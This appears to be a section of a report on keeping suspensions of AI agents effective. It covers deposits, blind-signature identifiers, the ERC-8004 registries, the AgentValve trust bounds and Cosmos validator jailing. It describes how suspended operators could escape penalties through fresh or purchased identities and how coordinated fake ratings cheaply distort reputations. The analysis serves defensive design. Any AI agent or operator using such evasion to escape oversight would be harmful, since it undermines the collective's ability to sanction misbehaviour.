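A deposit can make an agent serve its suspension without making honest newcomers wait. Suppose an operator pays a deposit for each identity and gets it back on leaving the collective only if the agent has no suspension left to serve. In the earlier example, with three rounds of probation, a deposit of 3.2 raises the loss for abandoning an identity to 6.4, about the same as for serving eight rounds of suspension. An honest operator loses only the use of its money until it leaves the collective.

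Someone has to decide when an operator forfeits its deposit, and Friedman and Resnick note that participants may not trust a central authority to do this. An entry fee avoids this problem because everyone pays it, but it burdens poor participants far more than rich ones. In their example, money matters 100 times as much to a poor participant as to a rich one, so a fee large enough to stop the rich from discarding their names keeps the poor out altogether. Deposits are less unequal, but a small operator may still be unable to raise the money, even if it would get it back.

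Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and issues them at most one such name per community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify a name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. Participants can still use ordinary names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does. In the model, once-in-a-lifetime identifiers restore almost complete cooperation without dues or fees.

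For AI agents, the applicant would have to be the operator, since an agent has no separate legal identity to check. An operator could still set up several companies and obtain a name for each, but that takes more time and money than copying a program. If names can't be replaced, a wrongful suspension is also harder to escape, so such a system needs a good appeals process.

### Public registries

Registries for AI agents already exist on a large scale, but they don't limit operators to one identity. The best known follow *ERC-8004*, a standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed to help agents from different organisations find and assess one another. It uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. One registry lists agents, another stores ratings from their clients, and a third is for independent checks of their work.

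Under the standard published by Ethereum, each agent has a permanent number, and nobody can erase the ratings attached to it. This helps a collective remember past suspensions, but only while the operator keeps using the same number. Anyone can register another agent, and a draft of the standard acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a suspended operator could buy one with a good record.

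Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all activity in the registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, most of which seem never to have gone into service. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and at least one working address. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the identities, up to 182 at a time.

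The ratings were even less reliable. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from other accounts. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated Sybil campaigns. Removing the suspect ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid rating, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. Raising or ruining a typical agent's reputation cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents in fees. A collective that based its influence weights on these ratings would be easy to take over.

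Another approach is to accept that operators will create many identities and limit what they can gain from them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities on blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. It describes a system that decides whether one agent may safely pay another. Each agent extends limited trust to agents it has dealt with, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these trust links with enough unused trust.

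Suppose an attacker controls two agents, and honest agents have extended trust of 10 to each. The attacker can create thousands more identities that all trust one another without limit, but payments from honest agents must still cross one of the two original links, so at most 20 is at risk at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the calculated bound.

SumUp, an earlier system, applied the same principle to votes. The principle would also suit suspensions, because a collective that closed the two links for T rounds would suspend every identity behind them, including ones it had never seen. One drawback is that new agents need a link from someone before they can take part, and in AgentValve a new provider has to pay a fee for its first one. Attackers can also use up trust between honest agents by giving them false bad ratings, although AgentValve limits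 this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid to honest agents.

### How blockchains suspend their validators

Some blockchains already suspend participants for a set time. In a proof-of-stake network, computers called validators vote on which transactions to add to the ledger, and each validator's voting power is proportional to its stake, the money locked up behind it. In networks built with the Cosmos SDK, a widely used software kit, a validator that stops responding is "jailed", which means it temporarily loses its vote and its rewards.

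Under the default settings in the Cosmos SDK's documentation, a validator goes to jail if it misses more than half of the last 100 blocks of transactions. It loses 1% of its stake and stays in jail for at least ten minutes. Its operator then has to send a request for it to return, and it regains its vote only if its remaining stake is large enough to earn it a place. Each network can change these numbers.

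A validator that signs two conflicting blocks, which could be an attempt at fraud, loses 5% of its stake and can never return under the same key. The temporary penalty, which carries a smaller fine, is therefore for failures that are usually accidental, much like Johnson's quarantine, and the request to return shows that someone has attended to the problem. The precedent supports suspending faulty agents, but gives little reason to rely on suspension alone against an agent that times its violations.

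New names are of little use in these networks because voting power depends on the money staked. An operator that divides its stake among ten validators has the same total voting power as before. An excluded operator can start a new validator, but by default it has to wait three weeks to withdraw its old stake, and the network can still take part of that money for earlier offences. Because the wait applies to leaving rather than joining, honest newcomers with enough stake can vote at once. An excluded operator with enough other funds can also start again without waiting.

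A collective of AI agents that copied this system completely would give the most influence to the richest operators, whose agents may not be the most accurate. It could instead weight agents by accuracy and use each operator's deposit to cap the total weight of that operator's agents. An operator would then gain nothing by creating more identities. If the collective also lowered the operator's cap until a suspension ended, the suspended agent could not escape the penalty by changing its name.
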